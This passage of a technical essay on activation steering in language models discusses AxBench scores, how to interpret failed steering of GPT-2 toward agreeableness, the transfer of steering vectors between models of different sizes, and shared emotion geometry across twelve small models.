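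Detection was also an easy test, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Many of the concepts could be identified by particular words, so AxBench is a better guide to steering topics than to steering personality.

The difference-in-means vectors scored 0.24 on average in both Gemma models, while prompting scored 0.71 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger. The larger model was better at following an instruction to include a concept but no easier to steer with a vector. This is only a rough comparison because the two models were tested on different sets of concepts.

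Sparse autoencoders scored poorly in 2025, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the features and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. The low score was therefore due in large part to which features the earlier researchers had picked.

### When a failure is evidence of absence

AxBench also shows that a null result can come from the vector rather than the model. Wu and colleagues tested ReFT-r1 and difference in means on the same concepts and layers. Both methods steer by adding one vector at one layer, but ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high. So for at least some concepts, the model had a usable direction that difference in means missed.

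A failed attempt to steer GPT-2 towards agreeableness leaves several explanations open, and each needs its own check.

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer | Try every layer, and small pushes at all layers together |
| Wrong strength | Start at about 1% of the residual stream's length and increase until the text breaks |
| Poor contrastive pairs | Try the same pairs in a larger base model, and write a second set in another style |
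| Nonlinear coding | Replace the whole state with one from an agreeable prompt, or train a nonlinear edit |
| Unsuitable behavioural test | See whether the score rises when an ordinary prompt makes the text more agreeable |

The replacement check should cover more than one layer, because inserting the correct state at a single layer did almost nothing in Shih and colleagues' experiment. When they inserted it at all the remaining layers, both models preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. Someone who ran only the first test could have wrongly concluded that the last token's state was irrelevant to the task.

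The choice of test questions can also produce a null result. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5, steering worked consistently on only one question set, GPQA. But vectors made from any of the question sets worked on GPQA, including those that seemed useless on the questions they were made from.

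Nobody has established why some behaviours are hard to steer in large models. Tan and colleagues suggest that their datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the models may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that one label may cover several behaviours. Any of these explanations could apply to agreeableness.

How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the experiment was to find a direction that exists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that GPT-2 has a steerable agreeableness direction. Let d be the chance that the experiment succeeds if the direction exists, and suppose it gives a false success 5% of the time if not. After a failure, the probability that the direction exists is

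0.5 × (1 − d) / (0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × 0.95)

With d = 0.3, this is 42%, so the researcher has learned very little from the failure. With d = 0.9, it is 10%. The researcher can estimate d by running the same procedure on concepts that other methods have already steered in GPT-2, such as sentiment. If the procedure often fails on those, its failure on agreeableness is only weak evidence that GPT-2 lacks the direction. If it nearly always works, d for agreeableness is probably still lower than that success rate, because a trait is harder to steer than sentiment.

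The experiment must also be large enough to rule out a useful effect. Suppose the effect of steering on a five-point agreeableness scale varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.6 points with 10 prompts, 0.3 with 50 and 0.1 with 400. Bhandari and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's agreeableness by only 0.3 points, so a test on 50 prompts could easily miss an effect of that size in GPT-2.

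Failure to steer agreeableness would be evidence against a steerable agreeableness direction if the same procedure reliably steers sentiment, the agreeableness test responds to agreeable prompts, and the effect is precisely estimated to be near zero. That evidence would apply only to the layers, kinds of vector and situations tested.

### Moving a vector from a small model to a large one

If vectors from small models worked in large ones, researchers could do much of their searching cheaply. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that this is possible when two models have the same tokenizer and similar training data. Such models may learn the same features and differ mainly in how they fit them into residual streams of different widths. A single linear map should then convert the small model's state h_S into the large model's state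 h_T for the same text:

h_T ≈ A·h_S + p

Here A is a matrix and p is a constant vector. Bello and colleagues fitted maps between layers at similar relative depths in Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, using text similar to the models' training data. They then converted steering vectors from the smaller model and added them to the larger one.

A steering vector is a difference between two states, so p should cancel:

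(A·h₁ + p) − (A·h₂ + p) = A·(h₁ − h₂)

The paper's formula keeps p, which would add the same offset to every converted vector, regardless of the concept it represents. This effect could be small, but it complicates comparisons between vectors.

The evidence for the hypothesis varies in quality. The converted refusal vector had about the same effect on Gemma-9B as the model's own vector, although each point on the graph averages only 15 replies. Bello and colleagues also tested Gemma-9B on Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and found that its answers with the two kinds of vector were highly correlated. This is weaker evidence because the same model answers the same questions both times, so the correlation would be high even if neither vector did much. Repeating the test with converted random vectors would show how much of the correlation comes from steering.

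They also report that the sparse-autoencoder dictionaries of the two models are close to linearly related, because predicting one from the other leaves a total error of about 114. But one would expect about the same error from unrelated directions. The dictionary has 16,384 directions, and if each has a length of 1, as is standard, predicting zero for everything would give an error of √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 adjustable weights per coordinate would explain about 22% of the variation by chance, leaving an error of about 113. A likely reason the reported fit is no better than this is that two separately trained autoencoders list their features in different orders, which the comparison doesn't correct for.

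Later experiments give better support for transfer within a family. *VERS* (2026) maps a direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 into larger Qwen3 models, without adding a constant. Steering with the mapped direction shortened the larger models' reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, but the researchers had to tune the steering strength separately for each model.

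Transfer between model families is less certain. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama worked well in larger Llamas but less consistently in Qwen models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that emotion vectors transferred between architectures in models that process both images and text. In some pairs of models, the emotion vectors had a cosine similarity near zero, yet a map fitted to 3,000 ordinary photographs made one model's vectors work in the other. Vectors from two models can therefore look unrelated simply because the models use different coordinates.

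None of these transfers starts from a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer one with 70 billion. A linear map from the smallest GPT-2 can reach at most 768 dimensions of a wider model, and it can't recover a distinction that GPT-2 doesn't represent.

### Emotions in twelve models

Different models can also arrange concepts in similar ways. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotion categories, including neutral, in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each of six model families supplied a base and an instruction-tuned version.

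All twelve models read the same short passages. For each model, Jeong averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all 21, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of emotions, which gives 210 numbers per model. If sadness is near gloom and far from joy in two models, their lists should be similar. Across five of the families, the rank correlations between these lists were 0.74 to 0.92.

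The exception was the base version of Gemma-3 1B, the smallest size tested, whose correlation with the other models was only about 0.20. Its activations were so anisotropic that Jeong considers the comparison unreliable. Anisotropy generally fell as model size rose. GPT-2 is smaller and also strongly anisotropic, so it might be another exception.

The agreement between models may come partly from the passages they read. If the passages for sadness and gloom use similar words, every model will place those two emotions close together. When Jeong compared vectors from passages a model read with vectors from text it generated, the correlation was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Different models reading the same passages therefore agreed more closely than a single model did across the two methods. Running the same comparison on word counts would show how much of the agreement the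 passages could explain.

Models that arrange emotions similarly can still behave differently. The arrangements in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.81, but the two models were at opposite extremes on Jeong's tests of compliance. Even if GPT-2 arranged emotions the same way as a larger model, an agreeableness vector might not have the same effect in both.

### GPT-2 as a testbed

The reasons for starting with GPT-2 are mostly practical. A researcher can try every layer, many sets of pairs and hundreds of control vectors on a laptop, while the same work on a 70-billion-parameter model would take far more computing power. Billa's results also suggest that small models can help screen simple concepts. A vector that passes strict controls in GPT-2 is a good candidate for testing in other models, though nobody can predict its effect there.

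The argument against screening ideas on GPT-2 is that researchers may drop some that would have worked in a larger model. Suppose, with invented figures, that they screen 100 ideas, of which 40 would work in a large model. If 30% of those 40 and 5% of the other 60 succeed on GPT-2, then 15 ideas pass, 12 of which would work in the large model. The 85 rejected ideas include 28 that would also have worked. With numbers like these, GPT-2 would be useful for finding promising ideas but bad at ruling ideas out.

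No transfer result so far justifies drawing conclusions about a large model from whether steering works on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The GPT-2 family would be a good place to start testing transfer, because its four sizes share a tokenizer and training data, as the transferability hypothesis requires. Researchers could map sentiment and agreeableness vectors from the smallest model into GPT-2-XL and compare them with vectors made in GPT-2-XL itself. If only the sentiment vector transferred, they would also need to check that GPT-2-XL's own agreeableness vector worked.
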